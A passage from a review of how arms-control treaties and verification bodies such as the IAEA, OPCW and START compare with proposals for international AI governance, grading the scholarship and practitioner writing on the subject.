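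Their passage on arms control is short. They expect states to fear that others will cheat secretly and that inspectors will learn their secrets. They call negotiations over verification "always fraught" and give the Chemical Weapons Convention as their example. Their sources include a book on the politics of verification, a case study of the INF Treaty and Zaidi and Dafoe's paper, and they thank George Perkovich, a specialist in nuclear policy. The passage is grade 2. Ho later wrote an article on the IAEA with Harry Law, and Hatz lists them among those who think it inappropriate to replicate any single institution.

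### Whom the IAEA inspects

The political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager write in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that the IAEA example "misleads" because the agency treats nuclear-armed states differently from other states. Smaller powers could accept intrusive monitoring because they relied on stronger states for their security, but major powers have been unwilling to depend on coalitions of weaker ones.

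Emery-Xu and colleagues make a broader historical claim. They find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they test this against three treaties that might seem to refute it:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that a nuclear-armed state hardly needed. British analysts had judged their extra deterrent effect "negligible" beside the megaton bomb.
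- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. Verification was also simple, because space is transparent.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well enough to matter, and the United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

This discussion of precedents omits the most awkward case, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia both joined it, admitted international inspectors and destroyed their declared stockpiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention in their own taxonomy, beside the IAEA, as a precedent for international verification. They could answer that both countries had nuclear weapons to fall back on. But a nuclear-armed state has a substitute for almost any other weapon, so that answer would make the rule very hard to refute.

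They prefer the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for governing powerful military technologies, and adapt it into a model called "NPT+". A few leading states would keep advanced AI among themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate other states with access to its benefits. Inspectors would have less to do, because tracking chips that move between countries is easier than monitoring activity within each country. The model would permanently divide states that have the technology from those that do not.

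NPT+ also depends on how AI develops. Extra warheads eventually stopped bringing a large advantage. If each improvement in AI continued to bring one, the leading states would have reason to race each other however well they excluded other states. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They see no shared understanding of stability in AI that could make a similar treaty possible.

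For cases where NPT+ is not enough, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider verified limits but set a demanding standard for them. The designers must know how quickly others would discover a violation, how long the violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could stop it before then. The IAEA makes much the same assessment for nuclear material, using conversion times measured in days or months, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Acheson-Lilienthal committee's 1946 conclusion that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" to argue that an international monopoly on the most advanced AI is worth reconsidering.

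The article is grade 2, though it tests its lessons on more treaties than most articles do. It includes a list of arms control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and focuses on why great powers sign them, not on what inspectors do afterwards.

### Five agreements compared

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how particular agreements work. They studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each, they described its purpose, its powers, how its members make decisions, and a case in which a state broke the rules or was suspected of breaking them.

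The comparison is most useful on decision-making, which other AI papers mostly neglect. The IAEA's board has 35 members, and 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members. Each region has a fixed number of seats, some of which go to the states with the region's most advanced chemical industries. New START's commission had two members and worked by consensus. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement could likewise reserve seats or extra votes for leading AI countries while still representing every region.

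The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, which has let Russia obstruct updates to the control lists, and the group has no procedure for expelling it. Other states have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, say that Wassenaar "is generally regarded as very successful". Both judgements can be true, because a group can be good at sharing information and still fail to revise its rules. For AI, failing to revise the rules would be worse than sharing information poorly, because a list of restricted chips becomes outdated quickly.

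Wasil and colleagues mainly conclude that verification is essential, but in two of their own cases the first public evidence came from people with inside knowledge or contacts, not from routine checks. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people and stayed hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. The nuclear treaty had inspectors who could follow up the accusation, while the biological weapons treaty did not. These cases favour an AI agreement that both protects whistleblowers and pays for inspectors.

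Wasil and colleagues give two reasons why the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, but do not separate them. A cheat could hide work in laboratories that nobody had to declare, and inspections could expose companies' secrets. The first problem calls for more access and the second for less, so a drafter of AI inspections would need to know which weighed more. They also attribute the protocol to VEREX, but that expert group only examined possible verification measures, and a later negotiating group drafted the text.

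The paper narrowly reaches grade 3 for its treatment of voting rules and inspection powers. It relies on treaty texts, factsheets and general histories, and describes no interviews with negotiators or inspectors. It is also short and covers five agreements, which leaves little room for the procedures inspectors follow inside a site.

### How far anyone studied the OPCW

Among the writers discussed here, only Wasil and colleagues study the OPCW. Ho and colleagues mention the Chemical Weapons Convention once but never name the OPCW, its inspectorate. Maas and Villalobos include the OPCW in a list of "underexplored" but potentially promising examples. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention in a table. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a volume on what existing institutions can teach about governing AI, has chapters on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and the main financial bodies, but none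 on the OPCW.

The gap was visible in 2023, and a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues partly filled it. The paper explains the OPCW's structure well and also covers Syria, where the use of chemical weapons went largely unpunished because Russia protected the government in the Security Council. But Wasil and colleagues credit the OPCW's power to conduct challenge inspections with a "crucial" role in its effectiveness, although no state had requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The power may have deterred some cheating just by existing, but nobody has shown this, and the paper does not discuss it.

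In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection. The accusation should have prompted a challenge inspection, which the United States could have demanded but did not. An AI agency with the formal power to conduct challenge inspections would face the same difficulty if governments preferred to accuse rivals publicly without requesting inspections.

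Wasil and colleagues also don't discuss how OPCW inspectors protect trade secrets when they visit commercial plants. Yet one of their main lessons is that agreements must balance openness against secrecy, which they illustrate with the failed biological protocol. The OPCW's inspections are a working example of that balance.

### Krawec's 24 tools

Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) is the most detailed study of any agency's working methods. Krawec observes that critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually dismiss the organisation as a whole, and she asks instead which of the IAEA's individual tools could work for AI. She takes no position on whether the world needs such an agency.

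The IAEA reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, in a process it calls state evaluation. Its analysts compare what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, mainly through inspections, and all other available information, including news, satellite images and information from other states. The strength of the method is that analysts can check a false statement in one of these sources against the other two.

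Krawec identified 24 tools within these streams and looked for an AI counterpart to each, both for the development of models and for compute. She then applied four tests of feasibility:

- **Technical:** how complex would the tool be to build?
- **Institutional:** would it need cooperation between countries, or could one party develop it alone?
- **Political:** who would be interested, willing and able to use it?
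- **Temporal:** could it start within about a year, or would it take years or decades?

She discusses three tools at length and gives each an overall rating.

| IAEA tool | What it does | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Gathers public material relevant to safeguards | A public database on AI models, companies and chip shipments | High, because it needs nobody's consent |
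| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states report more than their agreements require | Companies publish incident reports, safety test results and news of outside audits | Medium, because companies must be willing |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Itemises all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body must have the power to demand it |

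Krawec recommends that an independent research group build an AI equivalent of the IAEA's open-source information system. The IAEA's system searches the web for chosen keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and predicts how relevant it is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item and corrects the tags, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Her description suggests that an AI version would need only modest daily upkeep, though the group would need money and staff to build it.

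Under the voluntary scheme, a state can report exports of uranium ore concentrate, shipping routes or amounts of material below the thresholds in its agreement. It can also report quarterly or monthly when it is only required to report annually. Krawec compares this with the system cards that AI companies publish about new models, a practice that began in 2019. She thinks researchers can press for fuller disclosure and that the threat of legislation may encourage companies to agree.

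Krawec rates the inventory list as the least feasible of the three tools, but it is the most important to safeguards. It supplies the measured stock for the material balance, the calculation inspectors use to check whether anything is missing. The other two tools support that accounting, since open sources help analysts test a declaration and voluntary reports add to compulsory ones. Without a declaration, an AI database could alert researchers to a new data centre but could not show that its owner had broken a promise. The tools Krawec rates as more feasible therefore tend to contribute less to proof.

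This follows from her four tests, which all measure how easily someone could introduce a tool and not how likely the tool is to catch a violation. A government choosing among the 24 would need to know both, since a tool that is easy to introduce but misses most cheating could create false confidence.

The low rating for inventory lists also reflects the lack of an authority to collect them, not a technical problem, since data centre operators presumably know what equipment they own. That authority need not be a new world agency. Daley's design for a US-Chinese agreement, for example, relies on national law and a joint secretariat. If the two governments wanted such lists, their own regulators could start collecting them.

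The hardware list also differs from the nuclear plant inventory it is modeled on, which records material. Listing chips, memory and cooling equipment is closer to counting centrifuges. Inspectors could use the list to discover that chips had disappeared, but they would still need something like Shavit's training transcripts to learn what the remaining chips had computed.

Krawec's paper is a clear grade 3. It may deserve a 4, because she describes the daily routine of safeguards analysts in more detail than her published sources seem to provide, and she spoke on open-source analysis for safeguards at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2025, but she does not cite inspection records or interviews. More broadly, she recommends building AI verification on the same three overlapping streams and creating an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership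 on AI.

### The case against the nuclear model

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make the fullest argument that nuclear history is the wrong guide to AI governance in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel whose members let some countries have nuclear material for energy and deny it to those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without, and plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition.

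Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from another, ASML. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and trained models are easy to copy. Export controls can therefore give a country time to extend its lead, but they cannot stop the technology from spreading.

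Their second argument is that AI and nuclear technology have different uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons dominate nuclear politics. AI is useful throughout the economy, and most of its applications, even in armed forces, are not weapons. A strict control regime would burden ordinary business in a way that nuclear safeguards did not.

The third argument is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with performance. If that is right, an AI agency would have no natural point at which to raise the alarm. Panda similarly said that nobody could name an amount of compute equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might one day create a sharp threshold, but they think AI matters strategically well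 before then.

They would build on organisations that manage widely available technology, such as ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration. They conclude that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical work. On this view, the thin use of treaty history in AI governance is no great fault, because someone designing safety standards for commercial software has more useful things to read than the INF inspection protocol.

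In 2023 the non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the IAEA model might not be the best one for AI. According to Maas and Villalobos, Stewart thought that nobody could safeguard AI systems the way the agency safeguards nuclear material. They also cite Drexel and Depp, who doubted that governments would agree to such intense oversight even if it were technically possible.

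In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) discusses a comparison between the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company, who can also make a decision with consequences for millions of people. She thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful general capability. This difference matters for any treaty, because an inspector who checks whether a state has diverted material is not watching the people who might misuse a model, and is perhaps checking at the wrong time.

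The cartel argument is the strongest of these, and it seriously weakens proposals for stopping the spread of AI. It applies much less to an agreement between countries that already have the technology. New START did not depend on either party's control of uranium. The United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads and the means to make more, and each agreed to limits because it could check the other's compliance. The argument about thresholds is also weaker here, since the strategic value of a large arsenal changes by degrees too, and negotiators still chose a number. They had a unit that both sides agreed to count, which AI negotiators lack.

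### What the critics reject

The critics differ over what they want to discard. Kahn and Horowitz reject both the institution and the analogy. They say little about inspection methods, and the organisations they prefer have their own. Ho and colleagues point out that ICAO, for example, monitors whether countries have adopted its recommended rules and in some cases whether they enforce them.

Stewart rejected the comparison with safeguards but recommended another part of the IAEA's work, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which sends teams to assess how well countries protect nuclear material and facilities. Stewart thought a similar independent service could offer better lessons for AI. Writers have reason to learn more about the agency, because those who have heard only of its inspectors would miss the advisory missions.

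Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the institution can bind great powers, but they draw most of their evidence from nuclear history. Panda rejects a simple equivalence between compute and uranium, and wants AI writers to study the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty more carefully. Gibbons keeps one part of the analogy and criticises others. None of them argues that inspectors' experience is worthless. The excuse for neglecting treaty practice therefore depends on Kahn and Horowitz, whose case covers only attempts to stop AI from spreading.

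Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, after reviewing 43 works that use it. She accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways but denies that this makes the comparison useless. She finds that it also supplies concepts, warnings and bolder options, and that none of these requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

Her example of a concept is deterrence, which scholars have adapted to ask whether rival AI powers could hold each other's infrastructure at risk. The warnings include the Baruch Plan's failure and the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Writers such as Emery-Xu and colleagues can justify discussing bolder options, such as a monopoly over advanced AI, because officials once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority.

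Hatz's reply answers critics who say that the differences between AI and nuclear technology end the discussion. It is less effective against Kahn and Horowitz, who mainly object to policy copied from nuclear treaties. Hatz largely agrees with them on this, and reports that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits. She does not directly address their worry that the analogy inflates expectations and uses up time. Her best answer to it is that policymakers already invoke the comparison, so somebody has to check whether they have the history right.

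Her selection rules also bias her evidence, because they would have excluded writers who looked at nuclear history and found nothing worth recommending for AI.

The three uses need different amounts of knowledge. A writer can take the concept of deterrence from a textbook, and a general history of 1946 is enough to show that governments once considered radical plans. A reliable warning takes more, because a critic who says that IAEA inspection would fail for AI has to know which parts of it depend on measuring radioactive material and which depend on comparing documents, interviewing staff or reading trade records. Krawec's work shows that several parts do not depend on radioactivity, which critics of the whole institution can easily miss.

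The critics' objections to the nuclear model apply less well to chemical weapons inspections. Chemicals are useful throughout the economy, private companies make most of them, and the ban does not depend on any group's monopoly of an ingredient, so the differences that Kahn and Horowitz find between AI and nuclear technology are much smaller here. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a category of weapon that most governments already condemned, and no similar agreement exists about any kind of AI model. Still, the objection that AI is commercial and widespread is a good reason to study the OPCW, and nobody has yet examined its tools one by one as Krawec examined the IAEA's.

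## What arms-control practitioners and institutes have written about AI

People who have carried out OPCW inspections are the best qualified to do for that organization what Krawec did for the IAEA. If former negotiators and inspectors wrote little about limits on AI, that may partly explain any neglect of arms control in AI governance scholarship, because scholars had few practitioners to cite. The treaty texts and negotiating histories were still publicly available.

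Most of the arms control specialists who write about AI are academics or think-tank analysts, who work mostly from documents and interviews. Commentators often call anyone with a long career in nuclear policy a veteran of arms control, but what these people know differs greatly by role. Negotiators know what their government gave up to get a clause accepted. Inspectors know what happens when a host says that a room is off limits. Verification staff at weapons laboratories know how much an instrument can measure without revealing a warhead's design.

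### Kissinger and Allison

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the SALT agreements of 1972 as Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, worked on the nuclear arsenals of the former Soviet states as an assistant secretary of defense in the 1990s. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet and discuss how to prevent the most dangerous uses of AI.

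Kissinger and Allison argue that Washington and Moscow found shared interests while racing each other. Both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb and to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and once neither could attack without being destroyed in return, both had reason to limit themselves. But Kissinger and Allison see three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the nuclear programmes. Inspectors can count nuclear weapons, while AI is "conceptual" and hard to observe. And AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that last decades.

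In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison dismiss three proposals from that year: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's for abolishing AI, and Gary Marcus's for a global governmental body to control it. They argue that these repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because leading states would not give up sovereignty. Yet they end by recommending an agency comparable to the IAEA, without explaining how it would differ from the body Marcus wanted. They could answer that inspecting a technology takes less sovereignty from states than controlling it. The main problem would remain, because they describe the United States and China as the only AI superpowers, and neither has had to open its nuclear weapons programme to the IAEA.

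Kissinger's experience shows mainly in the order of the steps the essay proposes. The leaders would first talk privately, then appoint an advisory group of scientists and other experts without official status, as in "Track II" talks on other subjects, and only later begin formal negotiations. Most papers on compute verification start with the instruments, but the essay is closer to Panda and McKeon's view that politics is the harder part.

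The essay's treaty history is much thinner. It mentions that the superpowers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The SALT agreements that Kissinger helped negotiate made this a formal duty, and also banned deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's checks. An AI agreement would need similar clauses, for example on whether a government may disguise a data centre's power consumption, but Kissinger and Allison don't discuss them. They also say that only two countries have the computing capacity to train the most advanced models, but they don't ask whether inspectors could count it, as Shavit had proposed earlier that year. The essay is grade 2 on the four-grade scale, despite Kissinger and Allison's experience.

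*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply published in Australia by The Strategist, questioned whether Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while US export controls, imposed in October 2022, targeted China. The United States negotiated SALT while Western export controls kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union, so the objection is not decisive. But SALT did not limit those computers, whereas an AI agreement based on compute would count the same chips that Washington refuses to sell. China would have to either declare its smuggled chips or leave them out of its count.

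Allison (2024) again advised leaders to "consult history", and recommended the 2023 essay as a starting point.

### Former officials and the words of a commitment

Other former US officials have spoken mostly about AI in nuclear command, the systems through which a president receives warnings and gives orders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, the former White House senior director for arms control, and Chris McGuire, the State Department's former lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, describe how the United States came to promise that a human would remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

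A US commission on AI recommended such a restriction in 2021. When McGuire proposed it inside the government that year, Defense Department officials found the idea strange. The restriction went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more pressing concerns. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year, and in 2024 Biden and Xi made a shorter joint statement. Vaddi calls this a success but would not call it an agreement. Neither government can easily check the other, because each military closely guards how it uses AI.

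McGuire's most useful point is about wording. People often shorten the commitment to "no AI" in nuclear command, but it restricts only the decision to use a weapon. McGuire calls the shorter version "profoundly wrong" because AI could improve early warning. A treaty with that wording would ban systems that both sides want to keep. McGuire is applying treaty practice to AI, although the commitment concerns one military use and sets no limit on the models themselves.

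Vaddi, an arms-control practitioner, admits to being unable to keep up with McGuire on what AI can do, and thinks many nuclear specialists who now work on AI have the same problem. This is the reverse of the complaint that AI writers don't know arms control.

Rebecca Hersman, now at GovAI, previously ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that carried out US inspections under New START. The inspections had already stopped when she took over in 2022, but few people in AI governance have worked so close to them. Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, discussed AI and nuclear weapons in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

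Few in this group have written directly about agreements on AI safety. Two who have are Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled seven ex-officials, and Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. Koonin's experience is in science policy, not in negotiating treaties. Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate the uses of AI at home, but he thinks worldwide limits on its development are fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, because they are difficult to verify.

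The former officials are all American. Experts from all five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia and China, joined the Normandy P5 Initiative, which held four roundtables, the last in Geneva in December 2024, and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the initiative's focus gradually narrowed from catastrophic risks in general to AI and other technologies in nuclear command.

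### Where the inspectors are

Former inspectors have played a much smaller part in writing about limits on AI. None of the works discussed so far lists a former IAEA or OPCW inspector as its author. People with safeguards experience, such as John Carlson, who commented on Baker's 2023 report, appear as advisers. Confidentiality is probably one reason, since IAEA inspectors must protect what they learned in a country even after leaving the agency. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because an inspector can explain how to plan a visit without saying what happened at a particular plant.

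Safeguards specialists also have a more immediate interest in using AI themselves. At the August 2026 meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, one session covered technical uses of AI for safeguards, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Expands Research Reach and Uptake at INMM 67th Annual Meeting*. Another presentation covered disinformation as a threat to inspections. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the IAEA increasingly uses AI to analyse data from its surveillance system, and warns that fabricated images and text could help a state hide its activities. Both subjects matter to nuclear inspectors, but neither would help someone draft a limit on AI training.

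Laboratory staff have written a little more. Fujimoto and Benz, who called on AI researchers to help lead arms control, work at a US government laboratory but write as AI researchers. Vaddi now works in a policy role at Sandia, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and spoke in a personal capacity.

### Nuclear command, weapons, or AI itself

Five pieces published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that has promoted arms control for over fifty years, roughly show what its writers cover. Most appeared in its magazine, *Arms Control Today*, or on its news pages.

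The April 2025 issue had one feature on AI, by Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng. According to the Arms Control Association's contents list (2025), it was mainly about how language models could reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction, but Pan and Cheng also called for a framework to regulate the AI industry's effect on international security. The July/August 2026 issue carried the feature by Shaw, Herzog and Potter, and its news coverage included a Senate committee's rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* is about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

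Only the fifth piece, the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, is clearly about slowing AI itself, though the two features touch on the conduct of AI companies. Five pieces are too few to measure the magazine's coverage, but they fit the pattern elsewhere. A 2025 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, also dealt with AI's effects on nuclear security. Douglas Shaw helped write it.

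There is a good argument for focusing narrowly on AI and nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which launched a University of Pennsylvania project on agreements about the two technologies, expresses doubt that the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers", the United States, Russia and China. It argues that states may have more room to cooperate on AI in the nuclear domain than on most other questions about either technology. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi supports this view, but it concerns who may order a nuclear launch and does not limit what AI systems companies can train.

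Analysts who address limits on AI development often oppose them. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026 for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argue that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its industrial inputs. They also expect China, which is behind in models and chips, to use an agreement to slow others while it catches up, much as they believe the Soviet Union did with nuclear arms control.

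Their first point partly undermines itself, because the most important industrial input is chips, which can be counted. The second would be hard to dismiss, but it doesn't fit easily with Kimmel's view that China is reluctant to negotiate limits while it is behind. Which is right would depend on the terms of an agreement. A freeze at present levels would keep China behind, while a common ceiling far above those levels would let it catch up.

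*AI needs trust* (2026), a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that AI arms control will fail without ways to verify commitments, and that Australia could help provide them.

### The Asilomar principles

The meeting that Shaw, Herzog and Potter described took place at Asilomar, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026, with more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry. It produced *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, so they don't commit the participants or their employers.

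Berke and colleagues argue in their principles that military restraint must adapt to the new risks from AI. They recommend "behavioral arms control", which restricts what states do with a technology rather than how much of it they have, along with confidence-building measures and better crisis communication. They also say AI developers have a duty to help govern risks in advance. The title limits the principles to uses of AI in nuclear and biological security, so they do not include a ceiling on training or compute.

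In an accompanying article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model the day before the conference because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. They call for a standing forum, which could put inspectors in contact with the engineers who build the systems. The companies' own safety policies do not require such contact.

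Funding may also be drawing disarmament specialists towards AI. In the abstract of a paper for a June 2026 conference in Uppsala, Herzog noted that nuclear disarmament scholars often struggle to get funding and publish their work, while funders and journals give more attention to AI and climate change. Herzog uses this to argue for putting disarmament at the centre of work on global risks. This difference in attention also gives nuclear specialists a reason to write about AI even if they have nothing new to say.

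### The Uppsala research sprint

Hatz's centre, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, went further than most institutes by asking what treaty data implies for AI governance. About 60 people took part in its online research sprint on 13 and 14 April 2026. In its invitation, *Research Sprint* (2026), the centre asked whether strict verification deters states from joining a treaty or builds trust between them.

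Most of those who later presented results were newcomers. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for the June conference lists eight participants in the session on the sprint, five of them master's students. At the same time, Robert Kelley, who once led IAEA inspections in Iraq, was on the panel about verifying disarmament, with a paper on disabling warheads before dismantling them.

**Inspection.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose figures on who carries out inspections appear earlier, also found that the agencies' inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by treaty partners. They therefore propose a new AI inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW but relying mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important facilities, and other visits when the monitoring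 data showed an anomaly or a member state asked for one.

Few agencies have carried out inspections under an arms treaty, so the high rate of remote monitoring may mostly reflect the IAEA's cameras and the test-ban network's sensors. Those devices detect nuclear material and explosions, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation.

They also report that all ten clauses against interfering with "national technical means", such as spy satellites, are in bilateral treaties, and conclude that such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. But the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 test-ban treaty, both multilateral, each contain one. AI negotiators therefore have more precedents than the database suggests.

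They also make a less familiar point, that an AI inspectorate would have trouble keeping senior engineers. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits inspectors to seven years. The problem is smaller for checks like those Shavit proposed, since reading a chip's serial number doesn't take a senior engineer, though checking the transcript of a training run might.

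Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This addresses the most obvious weakness of the chemical weapons system, that its challenge inspections go unused. But a new customer can change a data centre's power use as much as a secret training run can, so a threshold low enough to catch violations would send inspectors to commercial sites far more often than the OPCW visits chemical plants. The host government would still have to let the inspectors in, which Iran has refused to do.

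In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving extra weight to the number of mechanisms, depth of access, automatic triggers and coverage of a weapon's whole life. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. The table gives the eight scores they discuss, with a last column added for this report.

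| Agreement | Score | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009, replaced by New START |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
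| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 | In force |

The four agreements with the strongest verification have all ended, and the three with the weakest are all still in force. Eight cases are too few to show that strict checks shorten a treaty's life. More likely, governments demanded strict checks when a treaty limited weapons they valued, and those were also the limits they most wanted to escape. Governments would probably treat an agreement on frontier AI the same way.

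The scores also depend heavily on the method. The Antarctic Treaty lets its members' observers go anywhere on the continent at any time, a right that New START inspectors never had, yet it scores below a biological weapons treaty with no inspections. Miars and colleagues conclude that access and triggers matter most, but they expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and triggers because deep access to AI systems would be hard to implement and justify.

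In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues analysed 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and think the opportunity for such agreements ended when relations between the great powers worsened.

The decline is real, but the figure of exactly zero depends on definitions. A 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required its members to accept IAEA safeguards, including the Additional Protocol. Tefera and colleagues also define verified compliance as checks by an independent body, but they give SALT, the INF Treaty and START as examples, and under those the two parties checked each other. Panda and McKeon complain about this confusion between safeguards and arms control verification, and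 its appearance in work from a disarmament centre shows that it isn't limited to AI writers.

Tefera and colleagues think a treaty like the one banning cluster munitions could create a norm against some autonomous weapons. In 2007 a group of states frustrated by the need for consensus in existing talks began negotiating that ban. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society. The resulting convention gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. A treaty without the United States and China would do much less to limit the training of advanced AI, because they are the two leading countries.

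The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Its introductory example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed but never ratified. In 2019, Donald Trump announced that the country would abandon it. A US president's signature on an AI treaty could be just as temporary.

The sprint is good evidence of contact between the fields. Its outputs reach grade 3 at best, because they compare specific mechanisms but draw on coded treaty provisions rather than inspection records. The sprint also lasted only two days, which left little time for checking.

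### Joint work now starting

Panda and McKeon proposed an "expert verification exchange" on 24 September 2026, at the end of their essay on nuclear lessons for AI. Panda is an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. McKeon manages nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, and previously worked on US-Russian arms control and US-Chinese nuclear relations at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to Carnegie Corporation's *James McKeon*. He was preparing a related new project at the time. Neither is a former inspector. They are well placed to start an exchange, but its value would depend on whether former inspectors and negotiators joined.

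They want technical work to begin now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and technical advisers to be ready when one becomes possible. They also warn against letting worst-case fears drive planning. An exchange could correct smaller errors too. The Center for Humane Technology invited two AI policy analysts, Tim Fist and Janet Egan, to explain verification on its podcast. The episode made a mistake that a former monitor would have spotted about CargoScan, the X-ray system American monitors used at a Soviet missile plant, and the episode notes correct it.

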